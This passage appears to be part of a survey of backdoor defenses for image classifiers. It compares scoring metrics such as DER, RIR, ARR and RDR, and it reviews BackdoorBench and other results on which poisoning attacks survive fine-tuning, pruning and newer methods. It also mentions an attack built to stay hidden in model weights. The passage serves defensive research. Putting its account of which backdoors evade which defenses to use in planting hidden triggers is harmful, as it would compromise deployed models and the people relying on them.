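This cap affects comparisons between attacks and makes averages hard to interpret, but it doesn't change how defenses rank against a single attack, because they all start from the same backdoored model. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an average DER of 0.63 for its best online method and 0.59 for the strongest competing method, both close to the 0.5 for doing nothing. Wu and colleagues found that ASR without a defense usually falls as the poisoning ratio falls. The low averages could therefore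 mean that strong backdoors survived, or that some backdoors were too weak to leave much to remove.

### The clip

Zhu and colleagues justify the clip by saying that accuracy or ASR rarely increases after a defense. But in their CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy rose in four of FT-SAM's ten results, with the largest rise, from 84.49% to 91.16%, against SIG. With the clip, DER counts this as no change. Xu and colleagues found that the clip also hides gains on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard.

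A score for backdoor removal arguably should ignore gains in clean accuracy, because they may come from extra training that would have helped a poorly trained model even without a backdoor. Clipping these gains to zero also keeps DER from rising above its maximum of 1. Without the clip, FT-SAM's score against SIG would be 1.019. However, a defense that leaves accuracy at 84% gets the same score as one that raises it to 91% if both lower ASR equally. DER also ignores increases in ASR. When Neural Cleanse failed against Input-Aware, ASR and clean accuracy both rose slightly, and the DER was 0.5, the same as if the defense had not changed the network.

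Despite these problems, DER is useful for surveying many results at once. It has fixed limits and no settings to tune, and anyone can calculate it from a published table of accuracy and ASR. Wu and colleagues use it for a heat map of attacks and defenses, which needs a single number for each cell. The map shows that most defenses handle BadNets well and that Blended is difficult on all four datasets. Patterns this large would probably show up under other reasonable weights, but a ranking of defenses whose scores differ by 0.01 might change.

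### Scores that count correct answers

DER rewards a defense for stopping the model from giving the attacker's answer, even if the new answer is also wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy (RA):

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{RA}_{\text{post}} - \text{RA}_{\text{pre}}) - \max(0,\ \text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{post}}) + 1}{2}$$

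In the earlier stop-sign example, both repairs cut ASR from 90% to 5%, but repair A raised robust accuracy from 8% to 85%, while repair B raised it only to 45%. If neither repair lowers clean accuracy, DER is 0.925 for both. RIR is (0.77 + 1) / 2 = 0.885 for A and (0.37 + 1) / 2 = 0.685 for B.

RIR also gives a low score to a model reduced to guessing. If robust accuracy rises from 0% to 10% while clean accuracy falls from 93% to 10%, RIR is (0.10 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 = 0.135, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. But RIR keeps the equal weights and the clip, and it also introduces a lower ceiling on difficult datasets, because a model can hardly classify triggered images better than clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, where an ordinary PreAct-ResNet18 has a clean accuracy of 57.81%, even a perfect repair would score only about 0.79.

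Falls in accuracy raise a similar difficulty because DER counts them in percentage points, regardless of the starting accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues applied adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) to a Tiny ImageNet model with a WaNet backdoor, ASR fell from 96.50% to zero and clean accuracy fell from 57.81% to 30.34%. The DER was 0.845, although the model had lost nearly half its accuracy. A model that started at 93% would lose about 30% of its accuracy in a fall of the same 27.47 points, but DER would subtract just as much.

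Dunnett and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the accuracy before the defense. Their accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

and their recovery difference ratio (RDR) compares robust accuracy after the defense with the same starting point:

$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

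The ideal value of both ARR and RDR is zero. ARR is 0.475 for the ANP result and would be 0.295 for the same loss from a starting accuracy of 93%. A perfect repair has an RDR of zero on any dataset, so RDR doesn't have RIR's ceiling. Neither ratio is clipped, so an accuracy gain makes ARR negative, as with FT-SAM against SIG (−0.079).

RDR rises if the trigger still confuses the model, but also if the defense has damaged the model generally. Subtracting ARR separates the two:

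$$\text{RDR} - \text{ARR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{post}} - \text{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

RDR is the accuracy that the repaired model still loses when the trigger is present, divided by the original accuracy. If clean accuracy in the stop-sign example had been 90% before the repairs and 88% after them, ARR would be 0.022 for both repairs. RDR would be 0.056 for repair A and 0.5 for repair B, so almost all of B's total accuracy loss would come from the trigger.

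Dunnett and colleagues plot the median ARR and RDR of each defense against its median ASR instead of combining them into one score. They draw a rectangle with its corner at the result for fine-pruning or plain fine-tuning. A defense inside the rectangle beats that baseline on both axes, whatever weight a reader gives to each. But the plot can't rank many pairs of defenses, because one has a lower ASR and the other a lower ARR.

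### Averages, worst cases and counts

A comparison over several attacks must still summarize whichever score it uses, and the choice of summary can matter more than the choice of score. Suppose that five attacks start at 100% ASR and that neither of two defenses reduces accuracy. The first defense reduces four of the attacks to 10% and has no effect on the fifth, so its average DER is (4 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.86. The second reduces all five to 28%, so its DER is (0.72 + 1) / 2 = 0.86 on each attack, and its average is the same.

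| Summary | First defense | Second defense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean DER | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Median ASR | 10% | 28% |
| Worst ASR | 100% | 28% |
| Attacks with ASR below 20% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The two defenses tie in the first row because average DER depends only on the average fall in ASR and the average loss of accuracy, unless the clip applies. Both defenses leave an average ASR of 28%. Average DER therefore hides a complete failure, just as average ASR does.

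The average would be the right summary if the five attacks were equally common in practice, but nobody knows how common each one is. The main argument for reporting the worst ASR is that an attacker who knows which defense the victim will use can choose an attack that survives it. Testing only the attack that looks hardest can miss the worst ASR, because a defense can fail on an easy one. Abad and colleagues found that the defense compatibility clustering left BadNets, the simplest attack in their study, with an average ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

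Adding attacks to a study can raise the worst ASR but never lower it, so defenses look worse in more thorough studies. The worst ASR can also depend on one unlucky training run. Like any summary of ASR alone, it ignores damage to clean accuracy.

A consistency score cannot replace one that combines backdoor removal with accuracy loss. Abad and colleagues measure consistency with the mean absolute difference score (MADS), the average distance between a defense's attack success rate (ASR) on each dataset and its mean ASR across datasets. A lower MADS means more consistent results, but a defense that leaves ASR at 100% on every dataset would have a perfect score of zero. Three defenses scored close to zero in their tests. Two of them reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing, and the third failed completely on that dataset.

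Another option is to count the attacks that a defense removes. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) both call a defense successful if the attack success rate falls below 20%. Xu and colleagues use a much stricter limit of 5%, and point out that such a limit also needs a minimum accuracy, because a defense can meet the limit by making the model useless.

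Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for six attacks on a ResNet-18 show how much these choices matter. The last three columns here count the attacks for which attack success rate (ASR) and lost accuracy both stay within their limits.

| Defense | Mean DER | Worst ASR | ASR ≤ 5%, loss ≤ 2 points | ASR ≤ 5%, loss ≤ 5 points | ASR ≤ 20%, loss ≤ 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 0.984 | 4.50% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
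| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 0.979 | 10.88% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 0.974 | 1.71% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.900 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Fine-pruning averages 0.900 even though it left BadNets at a 100% attack success rate (ASR). FT-SAM has the best average, and SAU has the best worst-case score. The number of attacks on which a defense meets the limits is most sensitive to the choice of limits for SAU. It rises from one to five when the allowed accuracy loss increases from 2 points to 5, because four of SAU's losses fall between 2.6 and 3.4 points.

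An average DER also depends on the attacks and models tested. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an average DER of 0.971 over eight attacks for its defense, TSBD. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, TSBD averaged 0.692 over six attacks. For one of those six, BadNets, TSBD left the model with a clean accuracy of 29.22% and an ASR of 91.38%.

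## Whether any defense works against every attack

In the large comparisons, every defense leaves a high attack success rate (ASR) against at least one attack at some setting, meaning some combination of dataset, network, poisoning ratio and hyperparameters. Such tests cannot prove that a defense against every attack is impossible, however many researchers run. One does exist when the defender has a large clean dataset, because the defender can train a new model on it from scratch.

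Whether a defense appears to work against every attack depends on how much a comparison covers. FT-SAM removed all six backdoors in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on one network and one dataset, and adversarial retraining worked against all eight standard attacks in TrojanZoo. A defense with no recorded failures may not have been tested in a setting where it fails.

### BackdoorBench's results on CIFAR-10

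The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives full CIFAR-10 results for eight attacks and nine defenses. The table shows the easiest and hardest attacks for six of those defenses, on a PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Defense | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
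| None | 91.32% | 95.03% | 93.47% | 99.92% |
| Fine-tuning | 89.96% | 1.48% | 92.78% | 96.11% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.31% | 57.13% | 93.17% | 99.26% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 89.87% | 2.14% | 92.17% | 97.69% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.05% | 1.27% | 93.47% | 99.92% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 84.17% | 0.73% | 86.58% | 2.19% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | 83.32% | 0.00% | 77.30% | 0.73% |

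Only ANP and ABL removed the Blended backdoor, and they lowered clean accuracy by 6.89 and 16.17 percentage points, respectively. The four defenses that failed to remove it lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.30 points. Fine-pruning did poorly on BadNets, probably because of the 2022 code or that single run. With a later version of the benchmark, fine-pruning removed the same backdoor in all 11 of Xu and colleagues' runs.

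Neural Cleanse left the model backdoored with the Blended attack unchanged, so its detector most likely missed the backdoor. All seven Neural Cleanse results published by Wei and colleagues match BackdoorBench's to the last digit. The two papers almost certainly report the same runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In Wu and colleagues' 2022 scatter plots, which use PreAct-ResNet18 and a poisoning ratio of 5%, only 24 of the 72 combinations of attack and defense on CIFAR-10 ended with an attack success rate below 20%, and ANP accounts for eight of those. Wu and colleagues concluded from the plots that most defenses can weaken the backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy. They are right about accuracy for most of the defenses, but the numbers better fit their statement elsewhere in the paper that most defenses other than ANP fail to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18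 and VGG-19. They repeat the favorable conclusion in the journal version, which covers 12 attacks and 16 defenses, and it may be more accurate there.

The next table covers all eight attacks. Each cell gives the ASR after the defense, first at 5% poisoning and then at 10%, rounded to whole percentages.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
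| BadNets | 4 / 1 | 17 / 57 | 5 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Blended | 99 / 96 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Label-consistent | 96 / 11 | 97 / 0 | 98 / 11 | 4 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 99 / 0 |
| SIG | 96 / 2 | 100 / 26 | 97 / 11 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LF | 94 / 78 | 98 / 99 | 94 / 48 | 98 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 98 / 0 |
| SSBA | 87 / 75 | 87 / 84 | 89 / 77 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Input-Aware | 89 / 2 | 53 / 0 | 97 / 2 | 90 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 93 / 90 |
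| WaNet | 31 / 17 | 26 / 1 | 50 / 23 | 86 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 95 / 0 |

The Blended attack defeats fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse at both poisoning ratios, and the Input-Aware attack defeats ABL at both. In some cases where ABL reduces the attack success rate to zero, it also greatly reduces clean accuracy. Against SIG at 5% poisoning, clean accuracy fell from 93.64% to 46.14%.

The other three of the nine defenses also fail against at least one attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which try to filter poisoned images out of the training data, never reduced ASR below 69% at either ratio. DBD, which first learns image features without using the labels, left the ASR of the Blended attack above 99% at both ratios.

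### ANP and I-BAU, the closest to exceptions

ANP's ASR never exceeds 12% in this table, but its threshold was probably chosen with access to the trigger. Wu and colleagues write that they fixed the threshold at 0.2, but their supplement lists a different rule, which allows accuracy to drop by up to 10%. The main results fit the second rule. They show an ASR of 0.73% on BadNets and a clean accuracy of 84.17%, while a separate experiment with the threshold at 0.2 gave 8.09% and 86.93%. The benchmark's current code allows the same drop in accuracy and also uses ASR to choose the threshold.

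A single-pixel BadNets trigger defeated ANP when the threshold was 0.2. The attack success rate fell only from 64.61% to 38.08%, even though clean accuracy dropped from 88.81% to 76.44%. A threshold of 0.4 worked much better, with an attack success rate of 2.17% and clean accuracy of 81.49%, but a threshold of 0.6 reduced clean accuracy to 57.70%.

ANP fails on some other networks. On MobileNetV3-Large with 10% poisoning, it lowered the ASR of Blended only from 98.76% to 95.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.43% to 75.56%. It left the Input-Aware model unchanged, with an ASR of 89.17%. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASRs of the same two attacks to 12.27% and 7.09%.

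There is less evidence against I-BAU, which wasn't among the nine defenses tested in 2022. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues report that I-BAU and ANP do relatively well at all five poisoning ratios, except against a few attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, I-BAU removed BadNets in all 11 runs, lowering clean accuracy by an average of 3.85 points, and it succeeded in at least half of the runs against Blended, WaNet and BPP. Its clearest failure was against Input-Aware, where Wei and colleagues measured a high attack success rate, but Zhu and colleagues did not reproduce that result.

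### Failures that do not overlap

For every attack and ratio in the PreAct-ResNet18 results, at least one defense worked, so these results don't support the idea that some backdoors are impossible to remove. They also suggest trying several defenses separately on the same model, but a defender without the trigger can't tell which attempt worked. Running the defenses one after another avoids having to choose among the resulting models, but their accuracy losses could add up.

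SIG on VGG-19 comes closest to an attack that no defense removes. With 10% poisoning, its ASR was 99.80% without a defense and between 97.77% and 99.94% after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures and ABL. DBD reduced the ASR to zero, but the resulting model's clean accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues did not run ANP on this network because it lacked batch normalization. These results cover only eight defenses, so they are weak evidence about what a different method could do.

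All of these results come from fixed hyperparameters. Wu and colleagues used the values recommended in the original papers or, where there were none, looked for values that reproduced a paper's published results and kept them for every other experiment. They argue that a separate search for each case would be unfair, because nobody could tell a defender how to repeat it. Some failures might therefore disappear with better hyperparameters, and fine-tuning in particular is very sensitive to its learning rate. A defender would still have to find those hyperparameters without seeing the attack success rate.

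### Tiny ImageNet

In the journal version, Wu and colleagues found that most defenses have a much lower defense effectiveness rating (DER) on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. A defense can have a low DER because it leaves the backdoor in place or because it damages the model, and both happen on Tiny ImageNet. Against WaNet, for example, ANP removed the backdoor but reduced the model's clean accuracy by nearly half, while shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) failed to remove the backdoor at all.

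Wu and colleagues describe ABL as very effective against all the attacks on Tiny ImageNet at 5% poisoning, although it failed against four of the eight on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio. The two sets of attacks differ, however, because the label-consistent attack and SIG can't reach 5% on Tiny ImageNet. They poison only images from the target class, and each class contains only 0.5% of the training images. The BadNets patch is also larger on Tiny ImageNet, which made that attack stronger than on CIFAR-100 or GTSRB.

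### Why more poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove

An attacker who poisons more images normally gets a stronger backdoor. Wu and colleagues measured these attack success rates on CIFAR-10 without any defense:

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | BadNets | SSBA | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% | 1.62% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.06% | 35.67% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.73% | 73.44% | 94.88% |
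| 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% | 94.91% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.03% | 97.86% | 99.92% |

When only 0.1% of the training images are poisoned, BadNets and SSBA rarely succeed even without a defense, so a low attack success rate (ASR) after a defense does not show that the defense worked. Blended, however, succeeds on more than half of the images at this poisoning rate before any defense is applied.

After fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation or Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate often rises with the poisoning ratio at first and then falls sharply. For example, after fine-tuning, the label-consistent attack succeeded 96.34% of the time at a 5% poisoning ratio, but only 11.34% of the time at 10%.

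Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the victim model already fits clean images. Before any defense, the model with 5% poisoning correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the model with 10% poisoning. The first model makes so few errors that its gradients are small and fine-tuning barely changes it. The second model makes more errors, and correcting them changes its weights enough to disrupt the backdoor. Its neurons' average activations on triggered images also changed much more during fine-tuning.

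The label-consistent attack is an extreme case, however. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it alters all 5,000 training images of the target class, so the network is never trained on an ordinary image of that class. The victim's clean accuracy is 84.59%, compared with 93.29% at 5% poisoning. This drop of almost nine points is about what a model would lose by misclassifying nearly every ordinary image of one of the ten classes. Fine-tuning then supplies the first unaltered examples of the target class, which probably cause most of the large gradients. SIG also keeps its labels correct, and its results show the same pattern.

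If this explanation is right, ASR should fall less for attacks that draw their poisoned images from all the classes. Under fine-tuning, it fell by only 3 points for Blended, 13 for SSBA and 15 for LF. Input-Aware doesn't fit, since its ASR fell from 89.34% to 1.72% although the attack never poisoned every image in a class. A crowded target class can therefore explain only some of the sharp drops.

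ABL depends on the poisoning ratio for a different reason. It works only if the images it isolates for unlearning, 500 on CIFAR-10, are mostly poisoned. When Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack at a poisoning ratio of 5%, none of the 500 were poisoned, so ABL trained the network to unlearn ordinary images. Clean accuracy fell from 93.29% to 75.91%, and ASR stayed at 99.37%. At a ratio of 10%, all 500 were poisoned, and ASR fell to zero. More poisoning makes the network learn the trigger faster, which widens the gap in loss that ABL uses to identify poisoned images.

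The loss on poisoned images doesn't always fall faster than the loss on clean ones. Wu and colleagues found that with BadNets it sometimes fell more slowly. They suspect that the random changes made to images during training interfere with the attack's small patch.

ANP can also benefit from more poisoning. Against SIG, it pruned 328 neurons when the poisoning ratio was 5% and 466 when it was 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a stronger backdoor makes the neurons responsible for it easier to identify.

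Defenses that filter the training data usually struggle more as the poisoning ratio rises, because more poisoned images are likely to slip through. The attack success rate (ASR) also rises with the poisoning ratio under channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which looks for unusually large weights. Wu and colleagues think the backdoor involves more neurons at higher ratios, so that CLP can't remove enough of them without reducing clean accuracy.

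Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds, and most of the curves showing these trends kept their shape. The main exceptions were ABL at low poisoning ratios, where the number of poisoned images it isolated varied widely, and Neural Cleanse, whose detector found the backdoor in only some runs.

### Why Blended survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes BadNets but not Blended from models with the same number of poisoned images, so the poisoning ratio doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be how easily small weight changes disturb each backdoor. Wu and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. They computed it from the loss's second derivatives on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, separately for clean and triggered images.

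For attacks that use the same trigger in every image, such as LF and SIG, the loss was generally flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. BadNets was an exception, with a very sharp loss on triggered images. The loss could also be very sharp for Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary between images. Fine-tuning has to move the weights further to break a backdoor if the loss around it is flat.

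The results at 10% poisoning fit this idea only partly. Fine-tuning removed BadNets and Input-Aware almost completely and greatly weakened WaNet, while LF survived. But SSBA also survived despite its sharp loss, and SIG had a flat loss but did not survive, perhaps because of its crowded target class. Wu and colleagues did not test whether sharpness predicts which backdoors survive, and they write that its relationship to performance needs further study.

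### The failures on repetition

Each result BackdoorBench published comes from a single run, so some failures could be bad luck. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2026 by repeating the benchmark's CIFAR-10 experiments at 10% poisoning with several seeds. They trained eight models with the Blended attack and five each with LF, FTrojanNN (which places its trigger in the image's frequencies) and Refool (which uses a reflection as its trigger). They then ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on all 23 models.

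The three defenses reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less in all 33 BadNets cases, but in only 1 of the 69 cases involving the other four attacks. A researcher who tested only BadNets would therefore have wrongly concluded that all three defenses are reliable.

The 5% limit is strict and treats a backdoor that a defense only weakened the same as one it left intact, so a looser limit might raise the count. But in BackdoorBench's runs, all three defenses left Blended with an attack success rate above 96%, so the count probably wouldn't rise much for that attack.

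Even the result on BadNets depends on how the victim model was trained. In most of BackdoorBench's attacks, the learning rate falls gradually during training. When Xu and colleagues kept it constant, the three defenses removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 cases. They used the same trigger and defenses, so an attacker who controls training could make even this simple backdoor harder to remove. Results also varied considerably between settings in Dunnett and colleagues' 122,236 experiments.

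### An attack that hides in the weights

Most attacks in these benchmarks were not designed to resist the defenses they are tested against. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests 17 defenses against older attacks and a new one designed to be inconspicuous in the model's weights. Many older attacks are hard to detect in the images or in the network's internal features, but they create neurons that stand out in the weights, which defenses that inspect the weights can exploit. Overall, the new attack withstood the defenses better than the older attacks did.

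A pruning defense could succeed against many older attacks because they all share one weakness. Testing it on more attacks with that weakness would make its record look stronger without showing whether it works on attacks that lack the weakness. The 17-defense test shows that an attacker can remove the weakness, but it doesn't rule out a future defense that relies on some other trace of the backdoor.

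## Whether newer defenses beat fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning

Fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning have served as backdoor defenses since 2018. In November 2024, Dunnett and colleagues tested 14 newer repair methods against them. Only FT-SAM and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) clearly improved on the older method of the same kind, and both lost more clean accuracy. They conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim. In 2025, the same group published more exact figures, which show that whether the newer methods do better depends on how many clean images the defender has.

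### The 2024 comparison

Dunnett and colleagues trained 288 victim models, one for every combination of these conditions:

- **Attacks:** BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, Input-Aware, BPP and WaNet
- **Datasets:** CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet
- **Networks:** PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large
- **Poisoning ratios:** 1%, 5% and 10%

They ran each defense on each model with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, and repeated every run with ten random draws of those images. The full grid for 16 defenses would have 138,240 runs, but they did 122,236, mainly because Neural Cleanse ran only on CIFAR-10, the I-BAU code doesn't work with MobileNetV3-Large, and channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses no images, so it needs no repeated draws.

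For each defense, they took the median of three measures across all runs: attack success rate (ASR), the share of the original accuracy lost (ARR), and the shortfall in recognizing triggered images correctly (RDR). Lower is better for all three. They compared pruning methods with fine-pruning, and retraining methods with plain fine-tuning.

No newer pruning method had a better overall median result than fine-pruning, though adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), batch-norm-statistics pruning (BNP), CLP and the neural polarizer defense (NPD) came close. ANP did better than two methods designed to improve on it, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) and adversarial weight masking (AWM), which learns a pruning mask from altered images instead of altered weights. RNP and AWM both preserved accuracy but usually left the backdoor in place. MM-BD, which caps the activations in each channel, also left a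 high median ASR.

The retraining methods had these medians relative to plain fine-tuning:

| Defense | ASR | Accuracy loss | Recovery of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | lower | higher | better |
| SAU | lower | higher | better |
| FST | slightly lower | slightly lower | worse |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | similar | similar | similar |
| PBE | similar | higher | similar |
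| I-BAU | higher | higher | worse |

None of the six beat fine-tuning on all three measures. FT-SAM and SAU also gave more consistent ASRs than fine-tuning.

### What happens when clean images are scarce

The 2024 results appear only as plots, but *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) gives exact medians for ten defenses over the same 288 combinations. It leaves out plain fine-tuning. The table shows seven of the ten, including IMS, the pruning method the paper introduces. Each cell gives the median percentages with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class.

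| Defense | ASR | Accuracy loss (ARR) | Recovery shortfall (RDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| AWM | 79.0 / 74.7 / 66.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.4 | 87.2 / 86.6 / 82.1 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.2 / 93.3 / 89.6 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
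| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 2.0 / 2.3 | 23.5 / 11.6 / 4.5 | 57.7 / 42.1 / 37.1 |

With 10 or 100 images per class, FT-SAM had better medians than fine-pruning on all three measures. With 2 images per class, FT-SAM still removed most backdoors but lost 19% of the original accuracy, while fine-pruning lost 3.2%.

In the 2024 study, Dunnett and colleagues found that scarce data hurts retraining more than pruning. These medians support that for clean accuracy, but the pattern reverses for backdoor removal. When the data fell from 100 to 2 images per class, the ASRs of FT-SAM and SAU hardly changed, while ANP's tripled and fine-pruning's more than doubled. ANP kept its accuracy with 2 images per class partly because it often failed to remove the backdoor.

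With 2 images per class, none of the ten defenses achieved a low ASR while preserving accuracy. Four had a median ASR below 10%, but each lost at least 17% of the original accuracy. The other six lost less than 10% of the original accuracy but left a median ASR of at least 29.5%.

The same number of images per class is also a different share of the training set on each dataset. A hundred per class is 2% of the training set on CIFAR-10, about 11% on GTSRB and 20% on Tiny ImageNet. In a smaller study, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues chose this unit because datasets differ in size and even 1% of a large one may be more than a defender can get.

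### Differences between attacks, networks and datasets

Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks for most defenses in the 2024 comparison. FT-SAM was less effective against both, and SAU was less effective against SSBA and WaNet. BNP did well against BPP but did worse against Blended than any other defense. Even against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, results varied widely for every leading method except FT-SAM and SAU.

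Most defenses did better against attacks that vary the trigger from image to image than against attacks with one fixed trigger. Dunnett and colleagues point out that several recent defenses specifically target varying triggers.

Changing the network affected most methods. CLP lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet-B3, and ANP and NPD left more backdoors in place on MobileNetV3-Large. SAU was the most consistent across networks. The choice of dataset often mattered even more. The defenses generally recovered the true class less well on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and less well still on Tiny ImageNet. ASR rose with task difficulty for ANP, NPD, FT-SAM and SAU.

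The poisoning ratio had little effect on most methods, though FT-SAM had a noticeably higher ASR at low ratios. BackdoorBench, by contrast, found strong effects. The results may differ because BackdoorBench plotted attacks individually, and more poisoning made some easier to remove and others harder. These opposing effects can cancel out in a median over eight attacks.

### Why newer methods might fail to improve

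One of the three explanations Dunnett and colleagues offer is overfitting. Retraining can change every weight in the network, and a few images don't provide enough information to set them all. They argue that current methods don't limit these changes enough. This explanation fits FT-SAM, whose accuracy loss rises from zero to 19% as clean data shrinks. But IMS only learns which channels to prune, and it still lost 17.3% with 2 images per class. Restricting what a defense can change may therefore not be enough to protect accuracy.

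Difficulty in tuning hyperparameters is a problem for some defenses, but it doesn't explain the overall ranking. Many methods have hyperparameters that a defender cannot tune without seeing the attack success rate, and holding out clean images for tuning would leave fewer for the repair. This affects ANP, CLP and NAD, which Wu and colleagues found sensitive to their settings. However, SAU and FT-SAM both did well, although by Dunnett and colleagues' count SAU has three loss hyperparameters and FT-SAM has none. I-BAU and RNP also have none, and both did poorly.

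The last explanation is that developers base defenses on traits they saw in a few attacks, such as the unusually large weights that CLP looks for, and assume that all backdoors share them. Nearly half of the defenses in the survey build a substitute for the trigger, which requires guessing the trigger's size and shape. Dunnett and colleagues found that methods searching for small, concentrated patterns had no clear advantage against patch triggers, and that those searching for faint, spread-out changes often failed against the Blended and SSBA attacks.

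The variation across attacks supports the idea that defenses fail when they make wrong assumptions about the trigger, but this can't explain every failure. I-BAU assumes the trigger is a single pattern, which fits Blended, yet Blended was still among the hardest attacks. Scarce data may explain more of I-BAU's poor performance. Wu and colleagues found that it did relatively well with 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, 2.5 times the most that Dunnett and colleagues used.

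### Default settings and the choice of conditions

Dunnett and colleagues ran the defenses with the default settings from BackdoorBench or from the original papers and code. This could disadvantage newer methods, because developers often choose defaults with thousands of clean images available, and a setting that suits 2,500 images may not suit 20.

Poor settings can worsen the baselines' results just as much, since plain fine-tuning is very sensitive to its learning rate. Coding errors can also worsen them. Xu and colleagues found three defects in their own fine-pruning code when they reread the original method. The defaults therefore don't clearly favor either the newer defenses or the baselines.

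Results also depend on the attack's settings. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) traces one disagreement about FT-SAM to the strength of the Blended trigger. Zhu and colleagues blended in the trigger image at a strength of 0.1, while BackdoorBench's default is 0.2, which makes the attack harder to remove. Dunnett and colleagues used the benchmark's defaults, which may explain why Blended was one of the attacks FT-SAM handled poorly in their tests.

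A median over many conditions also depends on how often each condition appears. For example, RNP has difficulty at poisoning ratios of 1% or less and on lightweight networks. If MobileNetV3-Large counts as lightweight, only a third of the 288 models avoid both conditions, so RNP could work well on all of that third and still have a very high median ASR.

Separate medians for each measure can also hide failures. Suppose a defense has three equally common outcomes: it removes the backdoor but halves accuracy, it removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy, or it has no effect. Its median ASR and median accuracy loss are both zero, although it succeeds only a third of the time. Counting how often a newer method beats the baseline on the same victim model, with limits on both ASR and accuracy loss, would avoid this problem.

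### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Four recent papers introduce methods that their authors compared with older ones:

- **IMS** learns a pruning mask together with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and the inverse should do the opposite. Channels that both tasks need are exempt from pruning.
- **PGBD**, from Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), first estimates the target class with Neural Cleanse. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on changes that move an image's internal features toward that class.
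- **D3**, from *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, moves the weights of the final layer as far as possible from their backdoored values while keeping the loss on clean images below a limit.
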